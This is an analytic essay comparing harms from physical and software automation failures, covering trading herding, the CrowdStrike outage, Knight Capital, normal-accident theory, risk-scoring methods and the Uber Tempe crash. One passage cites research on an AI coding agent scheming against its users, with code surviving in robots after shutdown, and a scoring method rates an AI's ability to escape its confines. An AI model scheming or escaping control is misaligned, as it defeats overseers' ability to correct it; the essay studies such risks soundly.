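The simulations are at an early stage. In April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Its tests would look at herding, in which many traders make the same move at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Breeden describes experiments with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, to find out which design features lead agents to herd. In these experiments, agents based on language models trade with each other in an artificial market. Such a test can show that a design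 tends to herd, but not how often it would herd at a real firm, where people set limits on trading and lose money if they set them badly.

Jonathan Hall, a member of a Bank of England committee, has warned that autonomous agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). In its November assessment, the committee raised a related concern about agents at different institutions responding to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

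Herding in a market is worse than a shared flaw in a fleet of cars, because each failure feeds the next. One robotaxi's crash in a hailstorm does not make the others more likely to crash. One agent's sale lowers the price, and the lower price may lead other agents to sell. If an initial shock lowers prices by d, and each fall prompts selling that causes a further fall k times as large, then

total fall = d / (1 − k), as long as k is less than 1

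If each fall in prices causes another k times as large, an initial fall of 1% grows to 2% in all when k is 0.5, and to 10% when k is 0.9. If k reaches 1, prices keep falling until something outside this loop stops them, such as a bargain hunter or a halt in trading. A market full of agents built on the same few models could have a higher k than one in which traders think differently from one another.

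It is plausible that the same model would act alike at different firms, but nobody has measured this. Two firms can give the model different data and goals, which may lead it to act differently for each. A language-model agent could also detect that prices were collapsing and refer the decision to a person, which the selling program in the 2010 flash crash could not do.

The committee's point about incentives seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on how the technology develops. A firm that lets an agent sell at high speed benefits from selling early, while other people bear part of the losses when prices fall as a result. Firms may therefore adopt such agents sooner than is good for the market, even if each judges its own risks correctly.

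### How software failures reach the physical world

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its software. The update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and they could not restart normally. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some emergency call centres in the United States lost service. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

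AI did not cause this outage. CrowdStrike uses machine learning to detect attacks, but the fault lay in an ordinary data file, which made the program try to read a 21st value from a list of 20. The case is relevant here because the faulty software stopped flights and operations without being connected to aircraft controls or surgical instruments. It disabled the computers staff needed for check-in, crew schedules and patient records.

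The physical harm that followed is hard to estimate. A postponed operation is often only an inconvenience, and hospital staff can switch to paper records. It is far harder to establish whether anyone died because an ambulance came late than to count the crashed computers. As with the wrongly cancelled prescription, most people affected by the update had some chance to limit the harm, which gives the physical view some support.

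AI may make such outages more likely even when it plays no part in the fault. Breeden points out that AI tools are finding many weaknesses in software, which companies have to patch quickly because attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs. She cites a CrowdStrike update that caused disruption. Robot makers can try new software on a few machines before releasing it to the rest, but a company that does the same with an urgent security patch leaves its other customers open to attack until they receive it.

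When many organizations depend on a few suppliers, one supplier's failure affects many of them. In November 2026 the Bank of England concluded from recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services that financial institutions should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

An AI coding agent changes only text files, but it can also affect the physical world if its code later runs in a machine such as a robot. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, consider a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the product code. They examine the danger of scheming, in which an agent secretly works against the aims of the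 people using it. One timing problem they discuss is that the agent's code may already be in shipped products when somebody detects the scheming. Shutting down the agent at that point would not remove its code from the robots.

An honest mistake could cause harm in the same way. Suppose an agent writes a routine that treats a missing reading from a robot's distance sensor as "nothing in the way". The routine passes every test because no sensor fails during testing. A year later, a connector works loose in a warehouse and the robot drives into someone. The person's injuries are no less severe because the failure began in a text file.

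This route leaves much more time for correction than a falling load or a swinging arm. Reviewers may have months to find the error, but they have to know what to look for. Barrett and colleagues found that companies in RobotCorp's position would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe for a given use). AI developers do not currently make such safety cases available to these companies.

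### Who pays when money is lost

Someone who favours the physical view may accept all of these figures and still consider the Cruise crash worse than Knight's loss, because money can be repaid but a crushed leg can't be replaced. A bad trade also mostly moves wealth from one owner to another, whereas a collision destroys health without transferring it to anyone. Much of what Knight lost went to other traders, who sold to it at high prices or bought from it at low ones, so the damage to society as a whole was a good deal less than $460 million.

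But the people who lost the money were generally not the people who received it. Knight's shareholders suffered most. The share price fell by about three-quarters in two days, and investors then rescued the company with $400 million in exchange for rights to most of it. Eleven months after the failure, Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (2013). Shareholders had at least chosen to own part of a trading company, but few can have known about the eighth server.

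Other investors had made no such choice. The SEC found that in 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by over 10%. Some investors got better prices than they would have otherwise, and some got worse ones. An investor who spent $10,000 on a stock that Knight had pushed up by 10% overpaid by about $900. To repay everyone who lost money, somebody would have to work out what each price would have been without Knight, and then collect from the people who had gained. Most of those who lost money probably never knew it.

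The Flash Crash was unfair in a similar way. Investors who held on through the afternoon recovered most of their losses, but those who sold near the bottom did not. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but a sale at half the earlier price could stand. Confidence also took longer to return than prices did. The Los Angeles Times reported in October 2010 that people partly blamed the crash for the slowdown in the markets since May.

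Repayment works when the loser is known, the firm at fault still has the money, and the payment comes soon enough to be of use. Knight, for example, nearly ran out of money. For a household, prompt payment may matter most, since a family that loses its savings can lose its home or go without medical treatment long before a court rules in its favour. Some virtual failures also harm people without taking their money, as when a chatbot encourages a vulnerable user to hurt himself.

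The objection therefore holds for most trading losses but not for much of the other harm. An airline can refund the fare for a cancelled flight, but a refund can't undo the harm to a cancer patient whose operation came too late because of an outage.

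## The case that structure matters more than the medium

Cruise's robotaxi and Knight's order router failed in similar ways. In each case, a function that had caused no trouble before ran in a situation nobody had planned for, and it acted before anyone understood what was happening. People who hold the structural view think such similarities matter more than the difference between a car and a trading program.

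### Normal accidents

This view owes most to the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) recount in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* how a small local problem and the operators' misunderstanding of the plant led to a crisis that nearly released a disastrous amount of radiation.

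In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow traced such events to a combination of complex interaction and tight coupling. In complex interaction, parts affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and operators can't see or quickly understand. Tight coupling leaves little slack between steps. Once a tightly coupled process starts, it has to finish within a certain time, according to a US health agency's summary of the book (AHRQ PSNet, *Normal Accidents*). Many healthcare organizations are complex by Perrow's standard, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

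In a system with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine in a way no designer foresaw and spread before operators can work out what is happening. Perrow called this a normal accident because it follows from the design of the system, not because it happens often.

Designers can't foresee every combination because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might affect each other, so 10 parts make 45 pairs and 100 parts make 4,950, not counting combinations of three or more. Perrow's remedy is modularity, dividing a system so that a failure in one section doesn't bring down the others. If engineers divide the 100 parts into ten modules of ten, and let each module affect the others only as a single unit, they have 450 pairs to check inside the modules and 45 between them, a tenth of the original number.

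Backups are a less dependable remedy. The space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal in case the first failed, but the first seal's failure caused the second to fail too. Leveson and colleagues add that the spare seal had made managers more confident about launching in cold weather. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Perrow nevertheless refused to call Chernobyl a normal accident. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he reserved the term for cases in which everyone tried very hard to be safe. He also excluded the financial crisis of 2008 and the Fukushima disaster, the latter because the plant's owner had ignored tsunami warnings. By this standard, Knight's loss was not a normal accident either, because nobody checked the technician's work. The Flash Crash is a better candidate. Such a strict definition makes the theory hard to test, because investigators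 can find somebody who was careless after most large accidents, which disqualifies the accident.

### Organizations that rarely have accidents

Other researchers replied that some organizations run complex, dangerous operations for decades with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and concluded that good organization can keep such systems safe. In their approach, known as high reliability theory, staff watch for small failures, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to daily operations. They also prepare to recover from surprises, and in a crisis they defer to whoever knows most, regardless of rank.

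Leveson and colleagues doubt that these habits explain the good records. The researchers who credited them chose organizations that were already safe, so they couldn't tell whether less safe ones had the same habits. They also observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain can postpone flights in bad weather. Air traffic control is less tightly coupled than it looks, because controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters. High reliability organizations also understand their technology almost completely and change it slowly, which is true of few companies that use AI.

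Whether it is safe to abort a landing depends on the surrounding traffic. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort one, and this is usually safe because there is little other traffic and the aircraft can go round again. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway.

Leveson and colleagues also criticize Perrow's theory. He rated whole industries for coupling and complexity and put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous quarter of his chart, yet commercial flying has a remarkably low accident rate. Mining ranks fairly low on the chart but has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some ratings from how often accidents happened, which would make the argument circular. Leveson and colleagues recommend rating each system's actual design instead, since two nuclear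 plants can differ greatly.

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by looking at how organizations change over time. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarizes their argument. An organization starts with careful procedures, and staff gradually depart from them to save effort. These shortcuts do no harm while each group can work at its own pace. Then an emergency forces the groups to coordinate closely again, and they find they no longer understand how their tasks fit together. High reliability theory explains the long safe period, and normal accident theory explains how it ends. Perrow disagreed because he thought coupling and complexity don't depend on how long a system has been running.

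The reconciliation is persuasive for organizations whose habits have slipped, but it can't cover every case. Knight's old trading function sat on its servers for nine years without causing harm, until new code rather than an emergency activated it.

### Safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both theories confuse safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. A system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses, and it can be unsafe even when every part is reliable.

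Her group's example is the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft. As its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced false signals, which was normal for that type of leg. The software treated the signals as proof of landing, as its specification required, and turned off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The spacecraft crashed even though every part had worked. Exponent likewise found no hardware or software fault behind the Cruise crash.

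Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers first state the constraints that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. They then check that something or someone, from the machine itself up to managers and regulators, enforces each constraint.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies this approach to AI and argues that improving the model can never be enough. Suppose engineers remove the bias from a program that predicts crime. Police officers may still use its output to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol too heavily, and those arrests then become data for the next version. Dobbe would include the officers and the source of the data in the system that engineers analyse.

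Whoever controls a process, whether a person, a program or both, has to meet four conditions:

- a goal, which includes the safety constraints as well as the task;
- the ability to affect the process;
- the ability to observe its state;
- an adequate model of how it behaves.

Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A system that classified people by risk contributed to the scandal. It could affect families through officials' decisions, but it relied on illegitimate inputs and had no safeguards or model of what a false accusation would do to a household. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes.

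This is strong evidence for the structural view, because the system produced only risk ratings. A more accurate model would have led to fewer false accusations, but it would not have given the families still falsely accused a fair way to contest the accusations.

Dobbe warns that engineers can't simply transfer these methods to AI, because its flexibility makes it hard to state all the constraints. The analysis also takes a lot of work for each system, so a quicker way to compare systems would be useful.

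### Scoring the structure

Williams and Yampolskiy offer a quicker method, based partly on Perrow's chart. An assessor works through these steps:

1. Choose several targets at different scales. In a chemical plant, they might be a valve, the flow through it and the reaction downstream.
2. Estimate the worst damage possible through each target by imagining that a malicious person controls it.
3. Rate coupling and the complexity of interactions around each target, to find the risk of a system accident.
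4. Rate each target's energy and knowledge gap, to find how much damage an accident could do and how far away its victims might be. The knowledge gap is the difference between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it.
5. Judge whether people could intervene in time.
6. Rate the AI itself from 0 to 3 for autonomy, complexity of goals, ability to escape its confines, and resemblance to a human.

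This table gives the risk of a system accident:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The table is equivalent to adding two scores, one for coupling and one for interactions. Low coupling and linear interactions each score 0, the middle ratings 1 and the top ratings 2. A total of 0 or 1 means low risk, 2 means medium, 3 high and 4 catastrophic. A high rating on one factor can therefore offset a low rating on the other.

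The other table rates the damage as low (L), medium (M), high (H) or catastrophic (C), followed by a number for the victims: 1 for operators, 2 for other staff and users, 3 for bystanders, and 4 for future generations.

| Energy | Low knowledge gap | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | H3 | H3 | C4 |
| Medium | M3 | M3 | H4 |
| Low | L2 | L2 | M4 |

The damage depends mostly on the system's energy level, which is low for household appliances and computers, medium for transport and mining, and high for nuclear power and space travel. A medium knowledge gap makes no difference, but a high one raises the damage by one level and extends it to future generations. No combination of energy level and knowledge gap limits the harm to operators alone.

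In the fifth step, the assessor records the delay between an output and its effect, to the nearest order of magnitude, and how often a person checks the system. The assessor also scores observability (how well people can see what the system is doing) and correctability (how easily they can fix a failure or switch to a substitute), each from 0 to 5. More instruments don't always improve observability. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and confused the operators.

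The recommended safeguards depend on the scores. A system that acts quickly and is hard to observe, or that people rarely check, needs extra monitoring unless its effects are trivial. One that people can neither correct nor switch off needs a backup that doesn't use AI. If the risk of a system accident is medium or higher, engineers should simplify the system around the AI and bring it under more central control. Targets that could do great damage need conventional safeguards and human oversight. A system that could significantly harm bystanders or future generations needs an ethics committee. If the AI itself scores 2 or more on any scale, its owners should secure it as they would against a weak human attacker. If it could score 3, they should also keep it off outside networks.

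The advice about central control conflicts with the theory behind the table. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that centralizing a system reduces its complexity but increases its coupling, so the change could leave the system's score unchanged.

### A robot vacuum cleaner

Their household example is a Roomba, a small robot vacuum. They choose its movement around the home and the cleanliness of the floor as the two targets.

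| Target | Worst damage | Coupling | Interactions | System-accident risk | Damage and victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | $200 | Medium | Moderate | Medium | L2 |
| Clean floor | $0 | Low | Linear | Low | L2 |

The robot takes seconds to act, but its owner may not check on it for weeks. It scores 3 for observability, although Williams and Yampolskiy also describe it as "only poorly observable". It scores the full 5 for correctability because the owner can reset it or sweep the floor by hand. All four ratings of the AI itself are 0. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest warning owners to look in the dust bag when something small goes missing, and adding an interface where people can see the robot's map and control the robot.

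The $200 covers what a malicious person might do with the robot, such as knocking over furniture or driving it down the stairs. In a footnote, Williams and Yampolskiy report that a similar robot has since hurt someone asleep on the floor by getting tangled in her hair, and that paramedics had to free her. They acknowledge that this was more harm than they had thought possible.

The paper describes the injury as later than its analysis, but the news story it cites is from 2015, six years before the paper was published. Its worst-case estimate was therefore too low even for accidents already on record. It considered an attacker and a room full of furniture but left out a person lying on the floor, which was the exposure that led to the injury. The robot needed very little energy to injure the woman, and its correctability score didn't help her because she could not free herself.

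### A fast trading system

The present author produced these scores by applying Williams and Yampolskiy's method to a hypothetical firm with $500 million of capital, whose machine-learning program trades on several exchanges. Williams and Yampolskiy did not score a trading system themselves. Some of the facts come from Min and Borch (2022), *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*. The fastest trading programs respond in millionths or even billionths of a second, and they react to one another's orders.

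| Target | Worst damage | Coupling | Interactions | System-accident risk | Damage and victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own holdings | $500 million | High | Linear | Medium | L2 |
| Market prices | Billions of dollars | High | Complex | Catastrophic | L2 |

Losses on the firm's own holdings mostly add up trade by trade, so those interactions count as linear, but prices depend on how thousands of other traders react. The delay is a few microseconds, and staff watch throughout the trading day. Observability is 2 because staff can see every order but not always the reason for it. Correctability is 4 because a kill switch cancels all outstanding orders at once but leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought.

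The first set of ratings shows why a slow robot can be safer than a fast trading program that never touches anybody. An owner who sees a robot vacuum cleaner heading for a vase may have time to prevent the collision. By the time a trader notices a strange order, the program may have sent thousands more, and other firms' programs may have reacted to them.

But the last column gives the trading system the same rating as the vacuum cleaner. Both run on little energy, so both can supposedly do only low damage, and only to staff and users. Knight lost $460 million using similar low-energy computers, and it distorted prices for investors who had no connection with the firm. The table never assigns harm to bystanders when energy is low. If the assessor raised the knowledge gap from medium to high, the score would jump to M4, which extends the harm to future generations and so seems ill-suited to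 a day's trading losses.

Williams and Yampolskiy's other examples have the same weakness. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and users taught it to produce hate speech. Williams and Yampolskiy rate Tay as catastrophic for system-accident risk but only L2 for damage, yet their recommendations call its potential for damage high. They also give L2 to HAL 9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for its control of life support, although the worst case is the death of four astronauts and the loss of $10 billion.

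Energy measures physical danger, so a method that uses it to predict damage still judges systems by their medium. An assessor could fix this by asking how much harm the target could do by any route, counting money and the number of people within reach as well as energy.

### Evidence from trading firms

Min and Borch examined both theories in trading firms. They and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, and they closely studied Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff. Tyler Capital had relied entirely on machine learning to develop its trading strategies since 2014. It is an exception to the general caution about letting learning systems trade.

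Some researchers conclude that automated markets are tightly coupled and complex in Perrow's sense. They cite research that found about fourteen small flash crashes in US markets on an average trading day. Most pass almost unnoticed, so a structure that often produces accidents doesn't necessarily produce serious ones.

Tyler Capital also had many of the habits that high reliability theory recommends. Its network supplier ran two fast cables under the Atlantic, far apart, so that one could replace the other. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both. If each cable were out of service one day in 1,000, and they failed independently, both would be out together about once in 2,700 years.

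The firm's program kept trading from a data centre near Chicago, but staff in London could no longer monitor it closely. The head of trading tried a slower tool from the exchange, decided it wasn't good enough and used the kill switch. Nothing had gone wrong with the trades. Afterwards the staff checked every order and reviewed their own response.

The decision was careful, but it took almost 30 minutes. At Knight's average rate of loss, a faulty program would have lost about $300 million in that time. Min and Borch expect most firms would respond much faster to a failure in the trading itself. They still think firms need automatic controls as well as good habits, because no team can react in microseconds.

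They also use the Flash Crash to show that one firm's caution can harm the rest of the market. That day, the New York Stock Exchange's public price data for several stocks arrived more than 20 seconds late on average, while the faster data it sold to trading firms had almost no delay. Many firms' programs compared the two feeds and paused trading when the prices differed. The official investigators thought these pauses were not a dominant factor, but later researchers have disputed that.

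Min and Borch suggest stricter duties for market makers, the firms that agree to keep offering to buy and sell. The London Stock Exchange required its market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day. A stricter duty could keep buyers in a falling market, but it would have to let a firm like Tyler Capital stop when it can't see what its program is doing.

The study is better evidence for normal accident theory than for high reliability theory. It shows in detail how sensible actions by separate firms can combine to cause a crash. It can't show that Tyler Capital's habits prevented accidents, because Min and Borch did not compare its losses with those of less careful firms. The firm also agreed to be named and hoped to set a standard for the industry, so it was not a typical firm.

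### How far to trust the scores

Structure can show how a failure might spread, but not how much harm it will do. Leveson and colleagues point out that a factory making teddy bears can have complicated processes and still be far safer than one making toxic chemicals. In the four-factor model, coupling and complexity mainly affect the chance of failure, how many people it reaches and the chance of correcting it in time. Severity depends on what the system can release or take away. Comparing coupling therefore makes much more sense between two chemical plants, or between two trading firms, than between a plant and a trading firm.

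The result also depends on where the assessor draws the boundary. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a component that controls cooling in a nuclear plant. One assessor might put the worst damage at a lost day of production, because a backup would take over. Another might assume that the backup fails too and the reactor core is lost. A third might assume that the containment also fails and the accident harms millions of people.

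The rating scale has only a few levels, so very different systems get the same rating. Tay and a nuclear power station, for example, are both rated catastrophic for system-accident risk. The ratings are also partly subjective because, as Williams and Yampolskiy accept, a process can look complex to a beginner and simple to an experienced operator.

They demonstrated the method on only three systems, one of them fictional, and left its use on real problems to later work. A proper test would have several people independently score many systems before any accidents, then check whether the systems with high scores went on to cause more harm. The vacuum cleaner example comes closest to such a test in their paper, and the estimate there was wrong.

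Newer schemes avoid some of these faults. The TrustX framework of 2026 scores an AI agent directly on how widely harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it, so a trading agent could get a high score even if it involves little energy. The 2025 work on frontier AI returns to Leveson's own hazard analysis, which looks for the conditions that could lead to a loss. An assessor applying it to the vacuum cleaner would ask what happens if the robot runs while somebody is lying on the floor.

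## The case that the people around the system decide the outcome

The robot vacuum cleaner that got tangled in a sleeping woman's hair would probably have done her no harm if she had been awake, or if somebody else in the room had switched it off. People who hold the sociotechnical view start from details like these and treat a machine and the people around it as one system. They think the same output helps or harms depending on who receives it, what role they have, and how much power they have to refuse it.

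Two failed projects show how people's power to refuse a system's output can limit the harm it causes. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas invested $62 million over five years in a treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, explain that the tool relied on medical guidelines and journal articles because privacy laws blocked access to patient records, and that its advice was often too general to be useful. The project ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient. In Michigan, by contrast, a state computer system wrongly accused 40,000 residents of fraud. MITRE's *Turning Lemons into Reflux* gives an error rate as high as 93% and adds that, with so little human supervision, the problem continued for over a year.

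The doctors could and did ignore bad advice, which nobody can do with an accusation from the state. The two systems differ in other ways too, but a 93% error rate in Houston would have lost the hospital money and frustrated some of its doctors.

### Drawing the boundary around people

Engineers usually judge a model by its inputs and outputs. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) calls this the framing trap when the outcome that matters comes after the model's output. Its main example is the risk score that some American judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A developer may guarantee that the scores treat two racial groups alike, but a judge decides whom to release, so the guarantee may not hold for the decisions.

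Suppose the tool recommends detention for 20 in every 100 defendants from each group. If the judge follows every recommendation for one group but only half of them for the other, the court detains 20 from the first and 10 from the second. The scores are as even-handed as the developer promised, but that guarantee does not protect the defendants from unequal treatment.

The consequences of an error also change when a tool moves to a new setting. In hiring, a program that passes a weak candidate gives the employer an extra interview, while one that rejects a good candidate ends that person's chances. In a criminal court, the worse mistake may be a false alarm that keeps someone locked up. Selbst and colleagues write about fairness, not accidents, but it seems reasonable to extend their argument to failures, because a promise about safety also holds only for the part of the system that somebody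 examined.

Raji and Dobbe make that extension themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a much-cited 2016 paper, sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong, and they compare its categories with real cases. In one, a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car's Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden it at any moment, a safeguard that researchers call safe interruptibility, but he didn't. That safeguard protects people only if someone knows when to use it, and investigators named overreliance on automation among the causes of the crash.

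### What each person knows and can do

How close people are to a system is a poor predictor of whether they can protect themselves from it. The table compares typical positions, and individuals will differ.

| Person | Knows about the machine | Expects | Can do when it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained operator | Its limits and controls | Rare errors, after many uneventful hours | Take over, if watching |
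| Customer | What adverts and daily use suggest | That it works as sold | Override it or stop using it, often too late |
| Patient | Usually very little | That a clinician has checked the advice | Question or refuse it, unless too ill |
| Child | Little, and may take it for a friend | Friendly, honest answers | Tell an adult |
| Bystander | Perhaps not even that it is automated | That it behaves as a person would | Move away, if there is time |

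A bystander's safety depends partly on guessing what the machine will do. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Uber's self-driving test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents over about 18 months, apart from the fatal one described below. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, noticed a similar pattern with Google's cars and suggested that they may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected. That explanation is plausible, but rear-end collisions are also common between human drivers in stop-and-go traffic, so the count alone can't show whether it is right.

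### Why watching a machine is hard

A trained operator is often a weaker safeguard than the table suggests. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching for rare failures. Even a motivated person can't keep close watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. The operator must also take over in an emergency, using skills that the automation has stopped them practising. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

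Better software can therefore make the whole system worse. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 km and its operator misses 10% of them, leaving one uncorrected mistake per 100,000 km. An update halves the mistakes, but the operator now sees so few that their attention drifts and they miss 30%. Uncorrected mistakes rise to 1.5 per 100,000 km. This effect is called automation complacency, a decline in performance caused by poor monitoring of an automated system. The NTSB cites research that has found it in a range of fields.

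Air France Flight 447 is a common example of lost skill. The Airbus crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Its flight computers followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. In Elish's account, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots and dropped the protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One of the two junior pilots then raised the nose, perhaps by instinct, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it.

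The angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which should have been about 3 degrees, eventually reached 41. The computer rejected this reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action set off the alarm. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, either. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

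Both junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, and lack of practice probably contributed. But an alarm that sounds when a pilot makes the correct move might have confused a well-practised crew too.

In an office or a courtroom, the problem is more often pressure to agree with the system than boredom. Selbst and colleagues suggest that some judges may defer to a risk score because it looks more rigorous than their own opinion, while others may resist it because a private company produced it. A judge who wrongly overrules a score also has more to explain than one who followed it. Over time, political pressure could shift how judges use the scores without their noticing.

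### The death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and blood tests later found methamphetamine, which may have affected her judgement. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and its video of the operator.

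| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | None yet | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her |
| 5.2 | Other | The software treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Still stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | It predicts she will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | The prediction changes each time |
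| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's lane, so it plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
| About 1 | Bicycle | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator starts to steer |

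The car hit her at 63 km/h. It had detected her in good time, but each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that "other" objects would stay where they were, so it never predicted that she would walk across the road. The design did not allow for jaywalking, even though Uber knew that people jaywalk and trained its operators to watch for them.

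Uber deliberately built in the one-second suppression because it worried about false alarms that would make the car brake violently for nothing. When avoiding a collision needed harder braking than 7 m/s², the software waited a second for the hazard to disappear or the operator to act. It did not warn the operator that it was waiting. If the collision had become unavoidable by the end of that second, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

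Braking at 7 m/s² starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to roughly 28 km/h, by the stopping-distance formula. A pedestrian hit at about that speed has a 10% risk of severe injury, according to Tefft's figures. The actual reduction would have been smaller, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Uber did this because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own system. But a British testing laboratory also tested the standard car on a closed course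 with a dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records contradict her. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided or softened the crash.

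Her job was close to the one Bainbridge described. She had completed the 18 km route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. But boredom doesn't fully explain what she did, because she set up her phone before she left the garage.

Uber had also removed the person most likely to notice a problem. Until autumn 2017, its test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. The company then gave both jobs to one operator, which let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as Cruise, used two. If a second person had looked away just as often, and independently, nobody would have been watching the road about 12% of the time, instead of 34%. The real benefit might have been larger, since people are less likely to watch television at the wheel with a colleague beside them, or smaller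 if each had relied on the other.

A camera filmed every operator, but managers seldom watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban in less than a year, and they retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. She had received a reward for good performance a few months earlier.

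Raji and Dobbe write that the official cause of the crash was Uber's "inadequate safety culture", but the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to the company's safety culture. Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing also contributed. The NTSB's finding supports the sociotechnical view less well than Raji and Dobbe's version does, though every level of its explanation still involves people.

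After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, monitored operators live and left Volvo's braking switched on. It also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation, a car running the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit the pedestrian.

### Who took the blame

Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had only limited control over. This protects the reputation of the technology, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. After the Three Mile Island accident, newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. Operators had turned off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but no instrument in the control room directly showed how much water was in it, and the tank they used to estimate the level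 stayed full throughout.

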